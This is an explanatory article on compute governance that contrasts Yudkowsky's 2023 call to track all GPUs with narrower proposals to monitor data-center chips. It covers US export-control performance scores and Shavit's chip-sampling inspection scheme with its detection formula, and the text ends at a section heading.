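# From tracking every GPU to monitoring data-center AI compute

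## The 2023 call to track every GPU and the narrower proposals

Compute governance is the branch of AI policy that works through "compute", meaning computing power or the machines that supply it. Unlike an algorithm, which anyone can copy in seconds, a chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship, house and power. A government that wants some control over AI development can therefore hope to find the chips and learn who has them. Tim Hwang wrote about this as early as 2018, and it became a public argument in the spring of 2023, in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

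On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for about twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone. One of its demands was "Track all GPUs sold." Taken literally, this would mean tracking the graphics card in every gaming PC. Most researchers in compute governance instead proposed monitoring the specialized chips in data centers, the large installations that combine thousands of those chips, and the companies that rent them out, while exempting gaming cards and personal computers. They argued that nobody trained the most capable models on consumer hardware, that very few companies made the chips used to train those models, and that people would accept oversight of data centers more readily than oversight of their own machines. These arguments were based on conditions in 2023, and both hardware and algorithms have changed a lot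 since.

### Chips, clusters and clouds

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Companies designed the first ones to draw video games, but training an AI model involves much the same arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of GPUs for AI training to around 2010–2012. In the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) estimated that chips specialized for AI are between 10 and 100 times as efficient as a general-purpose processor at this work. Their guest Lennart Heim, a computer engineer then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), accepted this as roughly right.

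The specialized products are data-center chips, which manufacturers build for servers. Nvidia's A100 and H100 were the standard ones in 2023. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is also a data-center chip, although it is not a GPU. An A100 or H100 cost between $10,000 and $40,000, according to Avital Balwit's article that year in the magazine Asterisk. Gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, are GPUs sold for personal computers. Balwit described gaming chips as similarly powerful, but she and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguished them from data-center chips by their weaker interconnect.

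Interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, and its bandwidth is how fast they carry it. A very large model cannot fit on one chip or even a few, so the developer has to spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle until the results arrive.

A cluster is a group of chips that work as one system. Sastry and colleagues use the word even for chips in different places, though AI developers nearly always keep them together in a large data center. A cloud provider owns chips and rents out their use over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, prefer the wider term "compute provider", partly to include big technology companies that train models on their own chips and so have no separate cloud provider that could report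 them.

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is running the model afterwards. In a chess program, training sets the numbers inside the neural network, and inference happens each time the program picks a move. A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models of its time, occupies a large cluster for weeks or months. Inference breaks up into many small jobs and needs much less traffic between chips, so, as Shavit pointed out, someone who obtains a finished model may be able to run it on gaming cards. Heim estimated in 2023 that inference still accounted for most of the world's AI computing, since every search query and chat message uses some.

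FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, and Heim complained of having to argue with newspapers about them. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a job, and FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs per second. Multiplying FLOP/s by the running time in seconds gives the total FLOP. For example, 5,000 chips that each sustain 10^14 FLOP/s will perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in six months, close to the 10^25 that Wiblin and Harris give as a rough figure for training GPT-4. A rule can therefore set a compute threshold, the amount above which it applies, either in operations or in chips and months.

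### The demand in TIME

Yudkowsky was reacting to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for new regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.

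The 2023 call to track every GPU was one of several proposed measures. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms improve. They would also make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, track all GPUs sold, and be willing to enforce the ban by military force.

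In the essay, Yudkowsky wanted large clusters closed, but for single chips he asked only for a record of the sale. His harshest measures applied to the same facilities that compute-governance researchers were also considering, although the call to track every GPU, read alone, could suggest that he was mainly after gamers.

Yudkowsky did not explain in the essay who would keep the record, whether it would cover resale, or what would be done about the millions of cards people already owned. The tracking was most likely meant to help enforce the shutdown, since without a record of where the chips went, it would be hard to tell whether someone had quietly collected ten thousand of them. The wording fits that purpose slightly oddly because it covers the RTX 4090 but not Google's TPU, one of the main chips for large-scale training. Yudkowsky is very unlikely to have meant to exempt Google. His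 later remarks about gaming cards were also milder than the 2023 text.

Still, the plain meaning of the four words is universal tracking, a record of every GPU sold, regardless of its type, owner or use. The alternative, data-center monitoring, covers only data-center chips, large clusters and cloud providers.

### The narrower proposals

The proposal to monitor data centers predates Yudkowsky's demand. Shavit, then at Harvard, posted the *Chinchilla* paper on 20 March 2023, nine days before the essay and two days before the open letter. The underlying idea goes back to at least 2020, when OpenAI researchers, whom Balwit quotes, observed that chips are physical objects that can be counted, tracked and inspected.

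Shavit proposed that inspectors examine a sample of data-center chips so that governments could check that nobody was using large numbers of them for a training run that broke agreed rules. The scheme excluded personal devices. Shavit acknowledged that this had limits. People can train small models, or adapt existing large ones, on a few gaming cards, and some of those models could do serious harm, such as computer vision models for terrorist drones. People can also copy a finished model without leaving a trace. And inspectors could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size, because people could use gaming cards and the many data-center chips that companies had sold before any such scheme existed.

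The closest thing to a reply to the essay was *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on 17 April. Muehlhauser mentioned "a recent TIME op-ed" only to say that he was less certain than its author about the size of the risk. He worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, but presented the ideas as his personal views. One idea was to track chips above a performance threshold and require a license for anyone who assembles large numbers of them. His example of a threshold came from the US export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China. He argued that undeclared chips could make the rest of a governance regime pointless. The same argument would support Yudkowsky's call to track every GPU, though the two men disagreed about which chips were worth tracking.

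In the 22 June interview, Heim responded to one group of critics, GPU owners who had been sharing pictures of flags with a graphics card and the slogan "come and take it". He said he was not worried about someone having one GPU, or ten, or hundreds, or perhaps even thousands. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips in one place, and some knowledge of who was using them. He estimated that this would cover probably less than 1% of all chips. When Wiblin asked whether he meant a share of the chips or of the computing power, Heim gave a vaguer answer, because data-center chips are so much faster than the rest. The figure is best taken as a guess about the number of chips.

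Balwit's article followed in the middle of the year. She worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Her plan starts with a registry of who owns each covered chip. The registry's keeper would update it whenever a chip changed owners, broke or was retired. Manufacturers already put a unique number on every advanced chip, so the registry would mostly have to match numbers with owners. Anyone with a large stock of chips would then have to register a training run before starting it and describe the planned model and its safety tests.

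Other proposals relied on the companies that rent out chips. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (GovAI, 2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues asked the British government to require AI companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, and compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those that banks carry out. They expected the checks to apply to only a handful of customers. In October, Egan and Heim developed the KYC idea in detail for the United States. They proposed setting the threshold in total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill. They left inference for later work.

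The most comprehensive text, by Sastry and colleagues, appeared on 14 February 2024. It was also under way before the essay, since Shavit had cited it as concurrent work eleven months earlier. Its nineteen contributors came from OpenAI, GovAI, several universities and elsewhere. They describe an international chip registry, compulsory reports from cloud providers and AI developers on the compute they use for training, and ways to monitor workloads without exposing trade secrets. Their first suggested guardrail is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from such measures. They present the measures as options rather than a program, and note that they disagree about which would be desirable.

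These researchers can be said to have recast the demand to track every GPU only in the sense that their proposals contrast with it; they were not answering Yudkowsky. Their texts also came from a small circle of people who read and cited each other, so their agreement on the narrow scope adds little support beyond the arguments themselves. Heim signed the British response, gave the interview, and co-wrote both the KYC paper and the 2024 paper. Sastry, Avin, Egan and Markus Anderljung each contributed to two of these texts, and Balwit built on Shavit's framework.

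### Narrowing by type and narrowing by quantity

The proposals narrow their scope in two ways that are easily confused. A rule based on chip type covers an H100 but not an RTX 4090, however many of either a person owns. A rule based on quantity covers only those who have, rent or use more than a certain amount of computing power.

| Text | Date | What it would watch | What it leaves out | Narrows by |
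|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 20 March 2023 | Training runs on large numbers of data-center chips | Personal devices, small-scale training, inference | Type and quantity |
| Future of Life Institute | 22 March 2023 | Large pools of computing power | Small pools, by implication | Quantity |
| Yudkowsky's TIME essay | 29 March 2023 | Every GPU sold; large clusters and training runs, in order to end them | No GPU at all; other kinds of chip, on a literal reading | Neither for sales; quantity for the shutdown |
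| Muehlhauser | 17 April 2023 | Chips above a performance threshold; big clusters of them | Chips below the threshold | Type for tracking; both for licenses |
| Heim, in Wiblin and Harris | 22 June 2023 | Owners of more than 5,000 data-center chips; big cloud customers | GPUs at home; smaller holdings | Type and quantity |
| Balwit, in Asterisk | Mid-2023 | Every data-center chip; training runs by large owners | Chips in cars, appliances and gaming PCs | Type for the registry; both for training runs |
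| Egan and Heim | October 2023 | Cloud customers above a compute threshold | Developers below it; inference | Quantity |
| Sastry and colleagues | 14 February 2024 | Data-center chips; large-scale training compute | Small-scale AI computing; non-AI computing | Type and quantity |

A rule based on chip type would cover a university laboratory with one H100 but not a cryptocurrency miner with 10,000 gaming cards. A rule based on quantity would cover only the miner, at least if it counts all hardware alike. A rule that applies only when both the type and quantity tests are met would cover neither the laboratory nor the miner.

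The term "chip registry" is therefore ambiguous. Balwit's version would list the laboratory's one H100, but would require advance registration of training runs only from holders of large stocks. Heim's would list only those with at least 5,000 chips. Balwit's registry would involve far more paperwork, but it could show someone gradually building up a stock before it reached Heim's threshold.

The texts also define the covered chips differently. Shavit and Balwit go by interconnect, Muehlhauser by a performance threshold, and Sastry and colleagues by purpose, covering high-end chips for AI use in data centers. In 2023 these tests picked out much the same products, but they could diverge if gaming cards became fast enough to cross a performance threshold while their interconnect stayed poor. A later Astral Codex Ten essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, offers a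 test for non-experts based on price. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop that cost less does not contain one.

The proposed thresholds for the number of chips were even looser. In a single conversation, Heim mentioned orders above 1,000 chips, a registry starting at 5,000, and 10,000 chips together as the worrying case, while a group of 100 did not worry him at all. He was thinking aloud, and nobody had yet had to write a figure into law. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold periodically, because more efficient training would change what a given amount of compute can produce.

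The two kinds of narrowing can also fail separately. A threshold by quantity becomes less effective if dangerous models come to need less computing power. Wiblin described this to Heim as a slide from regulating supercomputers to regulating mid-sized computers and one day laptops. A boundary by type works only while people cannot do serious training on the cards outside it, and in 2023 the argument that they could not relied heavily on interconnect.

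## Telling data-center chips from gaming cards

A rule that covers only certain types of chips needs a definition that officials can apply to actual products. They could classify a chip by how fast it calculates, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, or what its maker designed and advertised it for. The United States has used all three criteria since October 2022 in its controls on exports of AI chips to China. Those controls only decide which products need a license to leave the country, whereas a registry would also have to apply its definition to every later owner of a chip. The controls are still the best available test of such definitions, because companies with a lot of money at stake have had reason to look for loopholes.

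### From interconnect to performance

Under the first version of the controls, a chip needed a license only if it reached the limits on both calculating speed and interconnect bandwidth. The bandwidth limit exempted gaming cards, so the rules didn't have to define them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale that same month, exceeded the limit on calculating speed but had no fast link to other cards.

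Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. They were much the same as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security responded a year later with new limits. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as capable of training AI models as the chips inside them. The new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, as the National Law Review reported, and relied on computing speed.

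That change covered the RTX 4090 as well as the H800. The bureau gave gaming cards a separate exemption that depends on how the maker designed and marketed the product.

### The performance score

The rule measures speed with a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their data sheets. In practice, the score is the data-sheet speed in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers the chip multiplies.

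Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Many AI chips run about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so without the correction a company could pick whichever figure suited it. In the bureau's example, a chip scores 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

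There is one trap in the data sheets. Nvidia often advertises speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros and appears to run twice as fast. The score uses the ordinary "dense" speed, so a sparse figure has to be halved first. Nvidia's published specifications then give these results:

| | RTX 4090 | H100 (SXM server version) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 330.3 | 989.4 |
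| TPP (speed × 16) | about 5,285 | about 15,830 |
| Chip area, mm² | 608.5 | 814 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | about 8.7 | about 19.4 |

The H100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, both exceed 4,800, the main limit in the 2023 rule, and the H100 scores three times as high. The score somewhat overstates the RTX 4090's speed in training. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32-bit precision. Nvidia runs the RTX 4090 at half speed in that mode while the H100 keeps its full speed, so the H100 is about six times as fast.

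The rule's second measure, shown in the last row of the table, is performance density. This is the score divided by the area of the chip, counting only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors. It is meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer cut a chip that scores 6,000 into three chips that score 2,000 each, all three would be below 4,800, but each would have the same density as the original because its score and area would both be a third as large. Even a data-center chip that scores only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more.

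### The exception for consumer products

A product that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is outside the rule if it scores below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the rule covers it, but the exporter can use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. To ship to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter must have a written purchase order and notify the bureau before the first shipment. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notice and can refuse. The exception is never available for military users.

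| Score and density under the 2023 rule | Sold for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License needed | Exception available |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License needed | Outside the rule |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Exception available | Outside the rule |
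| Anything less | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

So an RTX 4090 can exceed the performance limit by about 10% and still go to a Chinese buyer without a license if nobody objects to the notice, whereas an H100 needs a license.

The seller's description can matter more than the hardware. Nvidia's L4, a small card for servers, and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same chip design. By Nvidia's published figures, the L4 scores about 1,940 and the RTX 4070 Ti about 2,560. The L4 is in the strictest category because Nvidia sells it for data centers and its density is about 6.6, while the faster RTX 4070 Ti is outside the rule.

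### The rule in late 2026

The bureau has repeatedly amended this part of the regulations. In February 2025, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected a license requirement it had added a month earlier. The 2023 text shows how officials distinguished data-center chips from gaming cards, but it is not a reliable guide to whether a particular card may go to a particular country in December 2026.

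Export rules still use the score. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials review applications to export some chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment.

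The laboratory test fixes a weakness in the 2023 method, which used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in its brochure. That works when companies want to advertise high speeds, but a company that wants to stay under a limit has reason to understate them. Without a test, the performance line also depends on the seller's description.

The license requirements also depend on who the customer is. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the bureau confirmed in May that the 2023 requirement still applies to subsidiaries in any foreign country if the parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

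The newest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers data centers that serve such companies remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that covered chips will go into a data center that provides these customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The change adds a quantity threshold to a system that had mostly narrowed its scope by type of chip.

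The November rule also tightens a presumption from an earlier regulation. If a chip designer lacks the bureau's approval, officials presume that its advanced chips belong in the strictest category and that the company designed or marketed them for data centers. Manufacturers of such chips now have fewer ways to show otherwise. An unknown designer can therefore no longer rely much on labeling a chip as a gaming product, though established companies seem to have kept more of the benefit of the doubt.

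### Why keep a line that depends on marketing?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied whether Chinese buyers could use gaming cards to get around the controls. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* recommended that the bureau keep the distinction between data-center products and others for now, because chip designers can work around technical limits and the researchers knew of no proposed definition that would prevent this. They wanted a technical definition to replace the distinction eventually. Until then, they wanted the bureau to refuse the exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs.

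Nvidia's products show how a company can design around limits. The A800 and H800 stayed under the interconnect limit. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, which scores about 4,710 by its published specifications, and later the RTX 5090 D, which scores about 4,750. Both are just under the limit of 4,800. Nvidia did nothing improper, since designing to a published limit complies with it, but the limit changed the products more than it restricted buyers.

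A line based on how chips are marketed isn't necessarily harder to get around, because changing a description costs much less than changing a chip. Commercial interest has been the line's main protection so far. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs, so Nvidia loses money whenever a data-center customer makes do with gaming cards. IAPS noted that GPU makers therefore have a reason to make consumer cards worse at large AI jobs, and that Nvidia has at times artificially limited their AI performance. IAPS also warned that this incentive could reverse if consumer cards became the only products that American companies could sell in China. A chipmaker would then profit from describing its products as consumer cards.

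Nvidia also uses its license terms to separate the two markets. The license for its consumer driver, the software that a computer needs to operate the card, prohibits use in data centers. When Nvidia introduced the ban in 2017, it made an exception for blockchain processing, so cryptocurrency miners could continue to run gaming cards in warehouses. The ban supports Nvidia's position that it does not sell these cards for data centers. But the license is a private contract that Nvidia can rewrite or decline to enforce, and it does not physically prevent anyone from using the cards in a data center. IAPS counted the driver terms among several practical problems that a determined buyer could probably manage, and suggested that Nvidia also void the warranty and withdraw support when it suspects that a card is in a data center.

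The more basic weakness is that marketing reflects the use the seller intended, while a government worried about large training runs needs to know what the buyer can do with the chips.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition separately to products near the boundary between data-center chips and gaming cards. It uses a threshold score of 4,800 for performance, the 2022 limit for interconnect, and the 2023 wording for marketing. The scores are again calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

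| Case | Performance | Interconnect | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 refitted for servers | In (5,285) | Out | Unclear |
| RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card sold for AI | In (about 8,000) | Out | Out, though the server edition is in |
| DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer | Out (about 2,000) | Out | Out |
| Second-hand A100 owned by an individual | In (4,992) | In | In |
| Warehouse of 10,000 RTX 4090s | In, card by card | Out | Out |

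IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards with new memory chips or reshape them to fit in servers. Neither change affects the score, because the formula leaves out memory, although the amount of memory matters a great deal for AI work. (An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24.) Under the marketing definition, the card's classification depends on whether we go by Nvidia, which sold it as a gaming card, or the workshop, which sells it as a server card. An export rule applies before the card reaches the workshop, but whoever runs a registry would need a way to find out about the conversion.

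Nvidia openly sells the RTX PRO 6000 for AI, but for use at a desk, and the 2023 wording concerns where a chip is used. The same card with different cooling is a data-center product. A contributor to the online appendices of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, discussed such cards in relation to a draft treaty to restrict AI. The contributor wrote that the desktop cards Nvidia markets for AI are often within about three times the performance of data-center GPUs on most measures, and would probably count as AI chips under the treaty. The H100 fits that estimate, scoring about twice as high as the RTX PRO 6000, but the newer B200, at about 36,000, scores more than four times as high. The contributor called these views weak and expected a technical body to settle the definition. Even so, the comment suggests that people who want strict limits do not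 regard all desktop hardware as exempt.

Nvidia's DGX Spark is a desktop AI computer, but none of the three definitions covers it. That is probably right, since its score is less than half that of an RTX 4090. The larger DGX Station is harder to classify. It stands beside a desk but contains a GPU of the kind that Nvidia sells for servers, far above all of the performance limits. An official would include it based on the chip, but might not based on how the machine is advertised.

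All three definitions count a second-hand A100 as a data-center chip, though the result looks odd. The A100 dates from 2020 and scores 4,992, while an RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. Under a marketing definition, a hobbyist with the A100 has to be in the registry, but a gamer with the faster RTX 5090 does not. A fixed performance limit would include both, and more gaming cards with each generation. When the bureau exempted consumer chips in 2023, its stated purpose was to keep the new limits from spreading to more and more of them. But the full exemption ends at a score of 4,800, and that threshold does not rise as gaming cards improve.

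Ten thousand networked gaming cards in one building are a data center in the normal sense of the term, even though the cards weren't marketed for that use. If they are RTX 4090s, their scores add up to about 53 million, as much as 3,300 H100s and more than four times the November 2026 threshold. Whether the scores would count toward that threshold depends on the type of card. Under the 2023 wording, an RTX 4090 remains a covered chip even when the exporter uses the exception, so its score would count. An RTX 5080 scores about 3,600 and is outside the rule, so 10,000 of them would add nothing to the total, although their combined score is 36 million.

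## Registering data-center chips and inspecting a sample

After officials decide which chips a rule covers, they must find those chips and learn how their owners use them. Shavit wrote the most detailed plan from 2023, for governments that want to check companies or each other. He assumed that an owner would break the rules only if nobody was likely to notice. Under his plan, owners keep their code and data private, and the chips that inspectors sample hold traces of their past work.

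### From the factory to the inspection

The plan starts at the few factories that can make these chips, where monitors count what comes off the production lines. Other plants then cut up the silicon wafers and package the chips, and if any go missing, whoever held them last is held responsible. When a chip reaches its buyer, an international body records its serial number and the buyer's name in a directory. Owners report later changes, as in Balwit's registry, and a claim that many chips were lost or destroyed can lead to an investigation. Shavit was willing to exempt individuals who buy data-center chips, such as a hobbyist with a second-hand A100, as long as they hold only a small fraction of the total.

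During training, each chip holds a slice of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and updates that slice at every step. Firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the slice into storage that the owner controls. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anything in the data changes and that nobody can turn back into the data. The firmware would store the hash where the owner cannot edit it, or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The weights would stay secret, but the owner could not later pass off other weights as the ones on the chip, because the hashes would not match. In Shavit's example, the firmware copies each chip's slice once every ten days on average. Chipmakers would have to build chips that run only approved firmware. There was some precedent for this, as Nvidia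 had already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards.

Inspectors can learn little from a slice of weights alone because they do not know what the rest of the network looks like. The developer therefore keeps a training transcript for each run, containing the settings and random seed, the training data in the order they were used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors check only a few stretches. For each one, they start from a saved copy, repeat the next k training steps with the recorded data, and compare the resulting weights W′ with the copy W that the developer saved at that point. The stretch passes if the two differ by less than a small tolerance, ‖W − W′‖ < ε. Some tolerance is necessary because hardware noise makes even identical runs diverge.

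The reruns take place on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and it reports only whether the transcript passed. Inspectors can then use the same cluster to check whatever the rule covers, such as the total FLOP, whether the training data contains hacking code, or the finished model's score on an agreed test.

Inspectors choose chips by drawing serial numbers at random from the directory. They visit the data center or have the servers brought to a neutral site, which owners worried about security might prefer. They look for physical tampering, read the stored hashes, and confirm the serial number, which also shows that the owner still has the chip. Shavit did not want to rely on remote reports alone, because a well-funded owner with unlimited access to a chip can undermine its security features. He expected most such attacks to leave visible damage.

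Inspectors cannot tell from a snapshot of part of a model's weights whether the training run was large or small, so developers would have to keep a transcript of every run that a snapshot might capture, including small runs that no rule restricts. Shavit left it to later research to find a way to prove that a run was short.

### Balwit's simpler registry

Balwit's plan in Asterisk needs much less new technology. She compared her chip registry to existing registries of cars, company shares and nuclear material. She thought a government agency would most likely run it, though an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog also could.

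Balwit added advance registration of training runs because someone with a lot of chips could be using them for hundreds of small projects. The AI company, the data center or both could file the form, and if both did, the regulator could compare their accounts. A developer planning a new language model would also report how the previous version had done in safety evaluations. If a run broke the rules, the authorities could impose fines, seize chips or stop the run. She wanted them to act within weeks or months because AI companies build and release models quickly.

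Her registry would be useful even if nobody could verify the forms, because an owner of 20,000 chips who registered nothing would stand out. She would check the forms with Shavit's snapshots, but she warned that the method had unsolved research problems and might be costly or leak trade secrets. As a fallback, she proposed that data centers report large runs and check who their customers are, which governments could require immediately.

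### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that they have to check in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of catching the run that inspectors want | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 1.27 × 10^26 |
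| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | Number of chips in the pool | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, and dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. The product of these two chances, q, is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The chance that N inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for N gives the fraction with the two logarithms. The factor Tm/T spreads those N inspections over the monitoring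 periods during the run.

For the example in the table, H/a is 1.47 million chip-days, so a run that lasts a year needs about 4,030 H100s, or 4.03% of the pool. A participating chip has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. That makes q about 3.83%, and log(0.1)/log(0.9617) is about 59. Shavit rounds up and gives 60 inspections a year, or about five a month, for a 90% chance of detection. (His caption puts T at 30 days, but his figures come out only with a monitoring period of 30 days and a run of a year.)

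These are some of his other results. The last three rows are projections for models with 280 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
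| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | Pool too small for the run | 58 |

Inspecting a sample of chips is practical for detecting very large training runs but close to useless for small ones. A run the size of GPT-3 needs only ten H100s for a year, so inspectors would have to check nearly a quarter of a pool of 100,000 chips every year to find one of those ten.

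Shavit's 90% guarantee covers runs that reach 2H, where H is the largest run the rule allows. A snapshot taken before a run passes H doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. For the same chance of catching a run by the time it reaches 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to put half that number into the formula, which doubles the inspections to about 120 a year.

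In other respects his assumptions are cautious. He assumes that a run uses each chip at full capacity. Real runs fall short of that, so they need more chips and are easier to find. He also calculates that using fewer chips for longer would lower an owner's chance of detection by less than 5%, because a longer run gives inspectors more opportunities to find it.

### What a smaller pool saves

When q is small, log(1 − q) is close to −q, so the number of inspections per year is nearly proportional to aC/H, the total computing power of the pool divided by the size of the run. For a fixed size of run, a pool with ten times as many chips needs about ten times as many inspections. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, that means 60 inspections a year for 100,000 chips, about 600 for a million and about 6,000 for ten million. This comparison is calculated from Shavit's formula and assumes that all the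 chips are equally fast. Shavit himself notes only that inspectors check a roughly constant fraction of any stockpile.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how many more inspections governments would need if they tracked every chip. If Heim's registry of large owners covered 1% of all chips, the top of his estimate, universal tracking would cover 100 times as many. Inspections would not need to rise as much, because most of the added chips are slow. If they all trained at a sixth of the speed of an H100, like the RTX 4090, and inspectors sampled chips in proportion to their speed, the number of inspections would rise about 17-fold.

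Each of those inspections would also take longer, because the added chips are scattered among homes and offices instead of sitting in racks by the thousand. For ethical reasons, Shavit had already ruled out policing personal computers.

Monitoring only larger runs also reduces the work. Raising the limit tenfold cuts the number of inspections needed to about a tenth, so a government could cover more types of chips.

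### Inspectors for the whole world

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to the same run, so Shavit also considered treating all the chips in the world as one pool. He assumed ten million chips, more than five times the world stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

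The world has since passed the ten million chips Shavit assumed. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts roughly 20 million shipped by the five largest designers by late 2025. But many of those chips are slower than the ones Shavit had in mind, and his formula depends on the number of chips times their speed. His ten million chips equal 30 million H100s in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold by around the end of 2025 were equivalent to just over 15 million H100s, about half of what he assumed.

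Computing power has probably also passed his figure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports growth of 2.6 times in a year, which would put the total near 40 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. The formula would then give about 300 inspectors to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP and about 30 to catch one of 10^26. These numbers are rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database leaves out smaller chip designers, does not subtract retired chips, and compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while Shavit used 16-bit.

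The estimate of how many inspectors are needed assumes that every chip has the logging firmware, that the directory is complete and that inspectors can recognize a false transcript. Meeting these conditions is a greater obstacle than finding enough inspectors.

### Proving that a training record is genuine

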